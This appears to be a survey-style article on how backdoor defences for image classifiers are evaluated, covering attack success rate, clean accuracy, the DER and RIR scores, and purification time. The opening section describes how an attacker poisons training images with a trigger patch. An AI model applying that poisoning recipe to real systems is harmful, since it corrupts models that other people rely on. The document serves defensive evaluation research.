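# Purification time and attack success rate as measures of backdoor defences in image classification

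## Backdoors, purification and the basic measures

In image classification, a machine-learning model gives each picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoor attack on such a model tampers with it during training so that it labels ordinary pictures correctly but gives the attacker's chosen label to any picture that carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Purification is the attempt to remove this behaviour from a trained model. Researchers judge it mainly by how often the trigger still works afterwards and how well the model still classifies ordinary pictures. Some also report how long the removal took.

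Training a large network is expensive, so many users hire a company to do it or download a network that a stranger has trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that either source could supply a model with a backdoor, and the simplest form of the attack is now called BadNets.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to answer "bird" on command. The attacker picks some training photographs at random, overwrites a 3×3 block of pixels in one corner of each with a black-and-white pattern, and changes their labels to "bird". The pattern is the trigger, "bird" is the target class, and the share of training images altered is the poisoning rate. Training then proceeds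 as usual. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) repeated this attack, known as BadNets, on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that about 75 altered images, a poisoning rate of 0.15%, were enough for it to work.

Poisoning rates need care because papers use different denominators. Those 75 images are 0.15% of the training set but 1.5% of the 5,000 images in a single class, and Tsipras and colleagues use both scales. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, divide the number of altered images by the number of all images. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, define the rate as the ratio of poisoned to clean data. These two definitions are nearly the same at 0.15%, but a rate of 50% means that half of the training set is poisoned under the first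 and a third under the second.

A frog labelled "bird" is hard to fit from its visible features, and training gives the most weight to images that the network gets wrong, so the network learns to rely on the patch, the one thing the altered images share. Tsipras and colleagues also tried putting the patch only on images that already belonged to the target class, and the attack mostly failed. With a quarter of the class altered, it passed 50% success for only one of the ten possible target classes, because the network could classify those images by their content without the patch. Attacks that leave every label correct, known as clean-label attacks, therefore need an extra step, such as distorting the images until their content is hard to recognise.

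Clean photographs don't contain the patch, so the model doesn't use the shortcut. Gu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with one bright pixel as the trigger, training a model for each of the 90 possible pairs of true digit and target digit. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some pairs it fell. A buyer who tests such a model on held-out clean images finds nothing wrong. In a street-sign detector, Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, which gave later researchers reason to hope that a defender could remove the backdoor.

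Some attacks use triggers other than a patch. The Blended attack lays a faint pattern over the whole image, SIG adds sine-wave stripes, WaNet warps the image slightly, and the Input-aware attack (called Dynamic in some papers) generates a different trigger for each image.

### Where purification fits among the defences

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common settings, sorts defences by when the defender intervenes. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the earliest defence is to search the training images for altered ones. Tsipras and colleagues tried a crude version of this. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 altered images by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the altered images were among the 300 most suspicious. A defender who runs the training can instead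 change the procedure so that the network does not learn the shortcut, but both approaches require the training data.

Other defences leave the model unchanged and screen or clean each image as it arrives. *SemPurify* (2026), for example, uses a text-to-image model to remove possible triggers from the input. It takes 0.51 seconds per image on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), so a service that handles 10,000 images a day would need about 85 minutes of GPU time every day.

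Purification changes a finished model once. Input-cleaning methods sometimes use the same word for changes to images, but from here on it means a change to the model. The defender has all of the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can edit them. The defender does not have the original training data and does not know the trigger or the target class, but does have a clean set, a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled images. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption in the literature, though a few methods, such as the pruning method CLP, use only the weights.

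Karim and colleagues put the usual size of the clean set at 0.1% to 10% of the training data, which is 50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. They also require a defence to preserve accuracy even when the model has no backdoor, since a defender may well purify a model on suspicion.

### The measures

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to image $x$, $y$ for the true class, $t$ for the target class and $T(x)$ for the image with the trigger added. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly:

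$$\mathrm{ACC} = \Pr[f(x) = y]$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, counting only images that do not truly belong there. This is the definition that Tsipras and colleagues write out:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t]$$

Robust accuracy is the share of those triggered images that the model assigns to their true class, $\Pr[f(T(x)) = y \mid y \neq t]$. Karim and colleagues call it the label correction rate. An image cannot count towards both ASR and robust accuracy, so the two add up to at most 1, as Wu and colleagues note.

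CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so 9,000 of its test images are not birds. Suppose that before purification the model classifies 8,910 of these as birds when the patch is added, giving an ASR of 99%. After purification, it classifies 180 as birds, 7,650 correctly, and the other 1,170 as some other wrong class. The ASR is now 2%, an ASR drop of 97 percentage points, and robust accuracy is 85%. The model still misclassifies the remaining 13%, though not as birds, and neither ASR nor clean accuracy counts these errors.

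The same example shows why the ASR must exclude the true birds. Suppose the purified model recognises 950 of the 1,000 triggered birds. Counting these correct answers as attack successes would raise the ASR from 2% to 11.3%. Even a flawless model would score 10%, and a defence could lower its ASR by making the model worse at recognising birds. The distortion shrinks as the number of classes grows, to about 0.1 points with a thousand equally common classes. Early work did not always exclude images of the target class. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) defines the ASR as the percentage of triggered images that receive the target label, and counts a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, so its figures are not exactly comparable with those from later papers.

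Some attacks need a different formula for success rate. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target (class 3 becomes class 4, and so on), and the attack succeeds when the model assigns a triggered image to the target for its true class. For a street-sign attack that aimed only to cause any misclassification, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defined success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean ones.

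Defence papers usually report the ASR drop and the ACC drop, each calculated as the value before purification minus the value after it. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) give the usual interpretation that a defence is stronger the more ASR drops and the less ACC drops. Several papers also combine the two drops into a single score, the defence effectiveness rating.

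Purification time is the wall-clock time that a defence takes to turn one backdoored model into a purified one on stated hardware. Karim and colleagues judge defences by purification time as well as backdoor removal, and timed theirs on an NVIDIA RTX 3090. The figure depends on which steps are timed. Their reported time excludes a matrix decomposition that their method needs beforehand, which adds 3.63 seconds for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network. The time of one run also excludes the search for good settings. Li and colleagues, for instance, chose the strength of their method's main term separately for each attack, and a defender who does not know the attack cannot directly copy that choice.

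### How the recurring defences work

The simplest defence is fine-tuning, in which the defender keeps training the backdoored model on the clean set, hoping that the changes to its weights will remove the shortcut. If the clean set is small, the model can overfit, fitting those images closely but getting worse on others.

Several methods keep fine-tuning as their core and add something to steer it:

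- **NAD** (neural attention distillation) starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model. The copy then acts as a teacher: the defender trains the original on the clean set while penalising differences between the two models' attention maps, which record where in the picture each block of layers responds most strongly.
- **FT-SAM** fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low error.
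- **NFT** (neural mask fine-tuning) learns a mask over the neurons, using clean images that the defender has blended together in pairs, a trick known as MixUp.
- **FIP** (Fisher information guided purification) rests on an observation by Karim and colleagues that backdoored models settle in sharper minima than clean ones, places where a small change in the weights raises the error steeply. FIP adds a penalty on sharpness and another on changing the weights that matter most for clean images.

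Pruning methods delete neurons. Fine-pruning is based on the finding that a backdoor uses spare capacity in the network. The defender runs clean images through the model, records how active each neuron is, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls below a set threshold. The defender then fine-tunes the model, because Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who expects pruning can make the same neurons carry both the clean and the backdoor behaviour.

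RNP, from *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), finds backdoor neurons by first making the model unlearn the clean set, which leaves those neurons largely intact. The defender then restores the model's filters using the same images and prunes the neurons revealed by the contrast between unlearning and restoration.

ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that small changes to the neurons, chosen to do the most damage, push a backdoored model towards the target class even when no trigger is present. They attach a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 to each neuron and solve

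$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi| \le \epsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the error on the clean set, $w$ and $b$ are the neurons' weights and biases, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the damaging changes, which may not exceed $\epsilon$. The setting $\alpha$ trades clean accuracy against removal. At the end the defender deletes every neuron whose mask has fallen below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so there is far less to learn, and Wu and Wang work with 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

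The last group of defences searches for changes to the image that act like a trigger. AWM, from *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022), recovers likely trigger patterns and scales down the weights that respond to them, using as few as one clean image per class. I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), trains the weights to resist the most harmful perturbation, and each update accounts for how that perturbation shifts as the weights change.

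*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduces NPD, which freezes the backdoored network and inserts one small linear layer to filter out the trigger. To train that layer without knowing the trigger or the target class, NPD takes the model's most likely wrong class for each clean image as the target and searches for a small perturbation that makes the model predict it.

### Why some of these are slow

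Purification time is roughly the number of update steps times the number of network passes per step times the time per pass, plus any preparation time. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass per step. Sharpness-aware minimisation needs about twice that, because it computes the gradient once to find the worst nearby weights and again at those weights to determine the update. FT-SAM, which uses this method, is therefore slower than ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps, whatever the hardware.

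An adversarial search can require more computation because the defender has to find the worst perturbation for the current model before each update, and each step of that search takes another forward and backward pass. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues train NAD's student for 10 epochs (full passes over the clean set) on 2,500 images in batches of 64, or about 400 updates. Zhu and colleagues train NPD's layer for 50 epochs on the same number of images in batches of 128, or about 1,000 updates, each preceded by a search.

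Defences that involve a search can still be fast. Wu and Wang cut ANP's search to a single step per update, and I-BAU's developers report an average of 7.35 seconds for attacks with one trigger and one target. Training fewer parameters can also save time. The fast version of FIP rewrites each layer's weights as a product of matrices and adjusts only the singular values, a short list of scaling factors. For a layer with 256 output channels, 128 input channels and 5×5 filters, it adjusts 256 numbers instead of 819,200.

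### The datasets

Five image collections recur in this literature. Three of them are GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs; ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web; and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32×32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32×32 |
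| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | varies, usually resized to 32×32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 64×64 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation set) | varies, usually cropped to 224×224 |

Wu and colleagues list CIFAR-100 at 64×64, which is not its native size. In their baselines, the same network design trained without any attack reaches a clean accuracy of 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. A three-point drop in clean accuracy is therefore a larger share of the original accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

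The amount of data in one pass over a clean set depends on both the number of images and their size. A clean set of 1% of the training data has 500 images on CIFAR-10 but about 12,800 on ImageNet, and a 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 one. One pass therefore covers about 1,250 times as many pixels on ImageNet, where people also tend to use larger networks. The number of classes matters too, since a defence that requires one clean image per class needs ten images on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet.

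## What the scores reward by construction

Some strengths and weaknesses of these measures follow from their definitions alone. For example, a widely used combined score ranks a ruined model above an untouched one.

### Percentage points and relative drops

A fall in ASR from 99% to 2% is a drop of 97 percentage points, or 98% of the starting value. The two figures are close because the attack started near 100%. They differ more when the attack is weak to begin with. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which introduced FT-SAM, the all-to-all version of BadNets succeeded on only 27.81% of triggered Tiny ImageNet images before any defence. FT-SAM reduced this to 2.09%, a drop of only 25.72 points but 92% of the starting value. The final ASR is about the same as in the first example.

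Percentage-point drops mislead in the other direction when the final ASR is close to zero, because they hide large relative differences. If two defences reduce the ASR from 99% to 4% and 2%, their drops of 95 and 97 points look similar, but the attack succeeds twice as often against the first. Reporting the ASR before and after purification avoids both problems.

Some papers mix relative percentages with percentage points. *SemPurify* reports in one sentence that its robust accuracy against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 is 19.8% better than the next-best method's, and that its clean accuracy is 1.56 points below the best. The 19.8% is a relative gain. The robust accuracies were 82.84% and 69.17%, a difference of 13.67 points, which is the figure comparable with the 1.56.

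### Averages over attacks

Most papers test a defence on several attacks and report the average. The FT-SAM paper reports an average ASR of 30.12% for ANP across ten attacks on CIFAR-10. ANP left an ASR below 4% for four of the attacks, but it only reduced SIG's ASR from 97.87% to 97.24%, and it left 84.82% for Trojan, an attack whose trigger is designed to excite chosen neurons. A defender has one model with one unknown backdoor, so the average is a poor guide to the ASR the defence will leave in that model.

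When ASR is averaged over $k$ attacks, a failure that leaves an ASR of $f$ on one attack adds only $f/k$ to the average. A defence that removes nine backdoors completely and misses the tenth averages about 10%, the same as one that leaves an ASR of 10% on every attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) derive the same dilution for clean accuracy, where a loss confined to one of $C$ equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only $1/C$ as much.

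The average also depends on which attacks are in the list. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 23.00% for ANP on CIFAR-10, 7.12 points lower than the FT-SAM paper, with the same network design, poisoning rate and share of clean data. Their list has eight of the FT-SAM paper's ten attacks and leaves out SIG and another clean-label attack. Removing those two from the FT-SAM paper's list lowers its average to 25.47%, which accounts for 4.65 of the 7.12 points. The rest comes from different results on Blended and Input-aware. Both papers report 84.82% for Trojan, which can't be seen from either average.

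### The sampling error of an ASR

Researchers calculate an ASR from a finite number of test images, so chance affects it a little. If a purified model would send a share $p$ of all possible triggered images to the target class, and a researcher tests $n$ of them, the standard error of the measured ASR is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With CIFAR-10's 9,000 non-target test images and a true attack success rate of 2%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / 9000}$, or about 0.15 percentage points, and 95% of measurements would fall between roughly 1.7% and 2.3%. At the same rate, the standard error would be 1.4 points with only 100 triggered images and 0.06 points with the 49,950 images outside the target class in ImageNet's validation set. For CIFAR-10, the standard error is largest at a true rate of 50%, at 0.53 points. For a clean accuracy of 93% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10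 test images, it is 0.26 points.

When no attack succeeds, the formula gives an error of zero, which is too optimistic. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit at $3/n$. An ASR of 0.00% on 9,000 images is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%.

The size of the test set rarely explains a gap of several points. ANP reduces the Blended attack's ASR to 57.38% in the FT-SAM paper and to 47.14% in Zhu and colleagues' paper, although both start from a model with a clean accuracy of 93.44% and an ASR of 97.71%. The gap is nearly fourteen times the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.74 points. Something other than the choice of test images must have differed, perhaps ANP's settings or the random choices made during the run. The standard error doesn't include variation from these sources, because its formula treats the purified model as fixed.

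### Combining ASR and accuracy in one score

The FT-SAM paper also introduced the defence effectiveness rating, which Wu and colleagues later adopted for BackdoorBench. With both drops written as fractions, it is

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{ASR drop}) - \max(0,\ \text{ACC drop}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence scores 1 if it reduces ASR from 100% to 0 without lowering accuracy, and 0 if it reduces accuracy from 100% to 0 and leaves ASR unchanged. Papers usually multiply the score by 100.

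If a defender does nothing, both drops are zero and the score is 50%. Many of the 50.00s in published tables come from defences that changed little or nothing. Readers who assume the scale starts at zero will think these defences half worked.

Suppose a defence damages a CIFAR-10 model so badly that the model gives every image the same label, and that label is not the target class. The ASR falls from 100% to 0%. Clean accuracy falls from, say, 92.96% to 10%, because each class contains a tenth of the test images. The DER is $(1 - 0.8296 + 1)/2$, or 58.5%. Leaving the backdoored model unchanged would give a DER of 50%, so the useless model counts as an improvement.

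Milder cases occur in published results. The FT-SAM paper's comparison includes ABL, which is meant to unlearn the backdoor while training a new model on the poisoned data. Against SIG, ABL reduced the ASR from 97.87% to 0.00% and clean accuracy from 84.49% to 48.06%. Few people would deploy a ten-class model that is wrong more than half the time, but the DER is 80.72%. A defence that kept all the accuracy and left an ASR of 36.43% would have the same DER.

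Because the weights are equal, one more successful attack per hundred triggered images counts as much as one more mistake per hundred ordinary images. Whether this is sensible depends on how often triggers appear and how much harm they do. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, equal weights are right only if a successful attack does about 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. That could be true for a face-recognition lock but probably isn't for a photo album.

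The highest possible DER also varies with the attack. If an attack starts at an ASR of $a$, no defence can score above $(1 + a)/2$. For the all-to-all attack that started at 27.81%, perfect purification would score 63.9%, well below ABL's score for its damaged model. FT-SAM scored 60.99% on this attack, close to the limit. Because attacks have different maximums, DERs averaged over different lists of attacks are not comparable.

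The two $\max$ terms count any rise in accuracy or ASR as zero. The FT-SAM paper justifies this on the grounds that such rises are rare, but its own CIFAR-10 results include clear exceptions. FT-SAM raised clean accuracy on the SIG model from 84.49% to 91.16%, and this 6.67-point gain did not increase its DER.

A combined score is also hard to check by eye. Zhu and colleagues report that NPD, given 250 clean images, reduced the ASR of a model attacked with SSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image, from 97.07% to 10.03% and its clean accuracy from 92.88% to 90.80%. The formula gives a DER of 92.48%, but the paper prints 88.29%. Swapping the starting ASR and the starting accuracy in the formula gives the printed number, and the same swap reproduces the paper's other DERs for 250 and 50 clean images. The error doesn't change the order of the defences in those columns, but it makes them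 look worse relative to the column for 500 images, where the calculation is right, so the printed DERs overstate how much a smaller clean set hurts.

### Rewarding the right answer

Wu and colleagues added a second score, the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the ASR drop with the rise in robust accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RIR} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{rise in robust accuracy}) - \max(0,\ \text{ACC drop}) + 1}{2}$$

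A defence now earns credit only when the model gives a triggered image its true label. The ruined model gets 1,000 of the 9,000 triggered images right by accident, so its robust accuracy is 11.1%, and its RIR is 14.1%. Doing nothing still scores 50%, so the ruined model now ranks below the undefended one, as it should.

| Outcome on CIFAR-10 | ASR | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
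| No defence | 100% → 100% | 92.96% → 92.96% | 0% → 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Ruined model | 100% → 0% | 92.96% → 10% | 0% → 11.1% | 58.5% | 14.1% |
| Successful purification | 100% → 2% | 92.96% → 91.96% | 0% → 85% | 98.5% | 92.0% |

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. In the last row, the two scores differ by 6.5 points because RIR, unlike DER, penalises the 13% of triggered images that the model now puts in a third class. When ASR falls and robust accuracy rises, DER minus RIR is half the increase in that share. Readers can therefore use both scores to work out how much of the fall in ASR comes from new misclassifications.

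RIR also has a ceiling, which depends on the dataset. Suppose a Tiny ImageNet model has a clean accuracy of 56%, and a defence makes it treat triggered images exactly like ordinary ones. The model's robust accuracy will then be about 56% and its RIR at most about 78%, even though the backdoor is gone. The same result on CIFAR-10 would score above 96%.

None of BackdoorBench's five metrics (clean accuracy, ASR, robust accuracy, DER and RIR) includes purification time, so two defences with equal values on all five tie even if one takes a minute and the other a week.

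### What the clock includes

A defender's real cost has several parts. Before the main run there may be preparation, such as training NAD's teacher. Then comes the purification itself, usually more than once because the defender has to find good settings, and each attempt needs checking. If the defender tries $k$ settings, the total is roughly

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{set-up}} + k\,(T_{\text{run}} + T_{\text{check}})$$

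Most published times include only $T_{\text{run}}$. Zhu and colleagues give 55.16 seconds for NPD on CIFAR-10, so a defender who tried 20 settings would spend about 18 minutes on runs alone. A method that takes three times as long per run but works at its default settings would take less time overall. FT-SAM has one main setting, the size of the perturbation it applies to the weights, which its developers set to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB. A defender with a new dataset has to choose this value again, though the FT-SAM paper found that a wide range of values worked on CIFAR-10.

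Checking the purification settings is difficult because the defender can measure clean accuracy but not ASR, which requires the trigger. Choosing settings by clean accuracy alone tends to favour gentle ones, which may leave the backdoor in place. Checking also uses trusted images that could have been used for purification.

Some defences, such as fine-pruning, test accuracy as they run. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (I-BAU) puts the number of pruning rounds at more than 100 in practice, which helps to explain why fine-pruning took 1,169 seconds in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. The I-BAU paper's own comparison instead reports the average time a defence needs to take effect. A researcher who has the trigger can see when that happens, but a defender can't and has to run the full schedule.

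### Paying once or paying for every image

Purification takes time once per model, while input cleaning delays every image. Abad and colleagues make a related distinction between offline defences, which have no time constraint, and online defences, which often have one.

Many input-cleaning defences are slow because they rebuild the image with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from a noisy picture and removes the noise over many steps. SemPurify takes 0.51 seconds per 256×256 image on an A100. In the same setup, its developers timed ZIP at 1.04 seconds, SampDetox at 12.2 and DataElixir at 15.3. Defences for object detectors, which locate things in a picture as well as naming them, can be slow for the same reason. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, nearly all of it for the diffusion steps.

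At 12.2 seconds each, 10,000 images take 34 hours, so a service that receives that many a day could not keep up with one GPU. More GPUs would clear the queue, but each user would still wait 12 seconds. NPD takes 55 seconds once, which is less than SemPurify's total time after about 108 images. That number is only a rough guide because the hardware and image sizes differ, but even if it were far off, NPD would still take less total time for a busy service. The comparison assumes that the defender can edit the model. Someone who can only use the model through a web service has to clean the inputs or go without a defence.

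### Seconds, epochs, operations and memory

Purification time in seconds matters to defenders because they have to wait for it and, on rented hardware, pay for it. But it also depends on the GPU, the software and how well the code is written. For example, the training program in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reaches 94% accuracy on an A100 in 3.29 seconds if it is compiled first and 3.83 seconds otherwise, although both versions perform the same $3.6 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations. If compiling alone changes the time by 16%, a gap of a few seconds between two research programs is weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

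The number of epochs does not depend on the machine, but an epoch of one method can take far longer than an epoch of another. Zhu and colleagues ran NPD for 50 epochs and I-BAU for 5, and the two took almost the same time, so an I-BAU epoch took about ten times as long. The I-BAU paper accounts for this by expressing each method's computation as a multiple of one ordinary training pass over the clean set. For I-BAU, that multiple is the number of rounds times the number of solver steps in each round. For one group of rival defences, it grows in proportion to the number of classes. Such a method would need a hundred times as many passes on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and each pass would be slower.

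Counting operations gives a finer measure that doesn't depend on the hardware, but *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to make training more efficient, points out that there is no universal definition of what to count. Running time is also not proportional to the number of operations. A more accurate version of the fast CIFAR-10 program uses 20 times as many operations as the uncompiled one but takes only 12 times as long.

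The number of trainable parameters is an even weaker guide, because larger images require more computation without changing the number of parameters. Karim and colleagues report that fast FIP runs almost five times faster than ordinary FIP, but it reduces the number of trainable parameters by a much larger factor.

A defence may not run at all if the GPU has too little memory. SemPurify is twice as fast as ZIP, but its peak GPU memory is 5,765 MB, compared with 1,579 MB for ZIP. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) argues that no single measure of efficiency is enough, and shows that models can rank differently under different measures. A usable report on purification would give at least the time in seconds, the hardware, the number of passes and the peak memory.

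### Retraining as the yardstick

A defender who has enough clean data could discard the suspect model and train a new one. The new model would have no backdoor and full accuracy, so a purification method slower than retraining would have no advantage. Retraining time is therefore the natural baseline for purification time. Timing both on the same machine and reporting the ratio also removes some of the dependence on hardware.

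Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch in 2018. Fine-tuning AlexNet, an early image classifier, took them less than an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days, at least 144 times as long. Researchers in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model, also compare their methods with retraining. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard and finds that it needs the most epochs of all the methods compared.

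The fastest program for training a CIFAR-10 model from scratch reaches 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds, while every purification method in Zhu and colleagues' comparison took at least 55 seconds. The program uses its own network design and a different GPU, so the times are not directly comparable, but these differences probably don't explain a 17-fold gap. Anyone with a clean copy of the full training set could therefore retrain a CIFAR-10 model instead of purifying it. Purification times on CIFAR-10 are useful mainly for what they suggest about larger models, which take much longer to retrain.

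Whether purification is faster than retraining depends on the training recipe. The fast-training paper mentions earlier studies that needed 72 seconds on an A100 to reach 94.4% accuracy. A purification method that takes 60 seconds would be slightly faster than that recipe but would take 18 times as long as the paper's new one.

Often the defender cannot retrain. Song and colleagues list three reasons: no access to the original data, the cost of computing, and constraints on a model that is already in use. If the attacker poisoned the original data, retraining on the same images would also put the backdoor back. In this literature the defender usually has 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images rather than 50,000, so they cannot use the 3.29-second recipe.

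*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (2024) concludes that the time a defence saves over retraining is an important measure when the training data are available, but that time is not a deciding factor when the data are unavailable. The second conclusion holds as long as every method finishes soon enough. Someone who purifies a small model once will see little difference between one minute and twenty. The difference can matter for an ImageNet model that needs several attempts, or for a company that purifies every model it downloads, even when retraining is impossible.

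### Comparing time, ASR and accuracy together

One run of a defence gives three numbers: its time, the remaining ASR and the remaining clean accuracy. Defence A beats defence B outright if A is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. If neither beats the other outright and they are not tied on all three, the choice depends on how much each number matters to the defender.

Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results illustrate this. The times are for 2,500 clean images, and the other columns are averages over eight attacks. NC (Neural Cleanse) tries to reconstruct the trigger, then uses it to repair the model.

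| Defence | Time (seconds) | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPD | 55.16 | 1.62% | 90.75% |
| I-BAU | 57.23 | 6.11% | 88.95% |
| ANP | 58.75 | 23.00% | 92.75% |
| NAD | 74.39 | 25.61% | 91.88% |
| NC | 896.45 | 57.38% | 92.27% |
| Fine-pruning | 1,169.01 | 15.49% | 92.51% |

ANP is faster than NAD and NC, leaves a lower ASR and keeps more accuracy. NPD beats I-BAU on the same three measures. ANP is 20 times faster than fine-pruning and keeps 0.24 points more accuracy, but fine-pruning leaves an ASR 7.51 points lower, so neither beats the other on all three. The same is true of NPD and ANP, because NPD removes far more of the backdoors but loses two more points of accuracy. None of the six defences beats NPD, ANP or fine-pruning on all three measures, even though fine-pruning is the slowest.

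NPD is only two seconds faster than I-BAU, and a small change in the code could reverse that. The researchers timed the defences with batches of 256 images but trained NPD with batches of 128 for the main results, so its time and ASR may not come from the same run. The averages also obscure differences between attacks. On Trojan, NAD left an ASR of 5.77% and ANP left 84.82%, so a defender worried about that attack would choose NAD, even though it loses outright on the averages.

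DER ranks the undecided cases by using a fixed exchange rate between accuracy and ASR and ignoring time. It gives fine-pruning 89.50% and ANP 85.87%. If time does not matter, a defender would prefer ANP only if they considered one point of accuracy worth more than 31 points of ASR, so DER's ranking looks safe. But fine-pruning takes more than ten minutes, so a defender with that limit would reject it whatever its score.

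A defence's results also depend on its settings. Raising ANP's pruning threshold deletes more neurons, which tends to lower both the ASR and the accuracy, and running more epochs usually takes more time. Running a defence at many settings produces a set of points, and its trade-off curve consists of those where no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on another. Wu and colleagues plot clean accuracy against ASR, with one mark for each pair of attack and defence, so the plot leaves out time and shows each pair at a single setting. Two defences' curves can cross, so that one is better given a minute and the other given an hour. A table with one row per defence cannot show this, and it favours the defence whose developers searched longest for a good setting.

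When a comparison includes more measures, one defence is less likely to be best on all of them. On Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, SemPurify beats ZIP on delay per image, average ASR (3.18% against 6.61%) and clean accuracy (83.71% against 81.25%). But ZIP uses less GPU memory, and a defender with a small graphics card may have no choice but to use it.

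## Surveys of what defence papers report

Readers can compare defences on time, ASR and clean accuracy only if developers publish all three. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published a count of how often developers do this, based on 183 backdoor defence papers from 2018 to 2025.

### How Abad and colleagues chose the papers

The survey covers 181 papers from nine leading conferences, with 48 from four conferences in computer security (IEEE S&P, NDSS, ACM CCS and USENIX Security) and 133 from five in AI (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and CVPR). It also includes two older papers from elsewhere, on fine-pruning and on STRIP, a method for detecting triggered inputs, because few defences are used more often for comparison in other papers' tests. Three quarters of the 181 date from 2023 or later. NeurIPS supplied the most, 45, even though its 2025 meeting was too late to be included.

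For each paper, the survey records the datasets, models, attacks, rival defences and metrics used in the tests, and what the defender must know and have. It also records whether the developers tried the defence on a model with no backdoor. About 80% of the papers come with source code.

The collection covers much more than image purification. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training, but some of these only detect a backdoor or screen inputs. Another third act during training. Some of the papers deal with language models or malware classifiers rather than images. The percentages below describe the whole collection, so reporting in papers on image purification may be better or worse.

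### How often each measure appears

| What the paper includes | AI conferences | Security conferences | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | about 65% | about 80% | about 69% |
| Clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% | about 46% |
| A test against an adaptive attacker | about 55% | about 67% | about 58% |
| Execution time | | | about 5% |

The combined figures for attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy are averages weighted by the number of papers. Abad and colleagues report the other two combined figures themselves. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to work despite it.

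Five per cent of 183 is about nine papers, so small coding decisions affect the figure. If the survey team had missed running times in nine appendices, the true share would be about 10%. The main finding would still hold, because about nine papers in ten would report no time. Abad and colleagues compared their survey with five earlier reviews and benchmarks, none of which covered execution time.

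The few published times are probably not typical either. Researchers have more reason to time a fast defence than a slow one, so the published figures may make defences as a group look faster than they are.

A count like this is evidence about reporting habits, not about whether the missing times would change which defence looks best. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, for example, missing times would matter little to a defender choosing among the four fastest defences, but could matter to one considering either of the two slow ones. Only experiments that time many defences on the same machine can show which case is more common.

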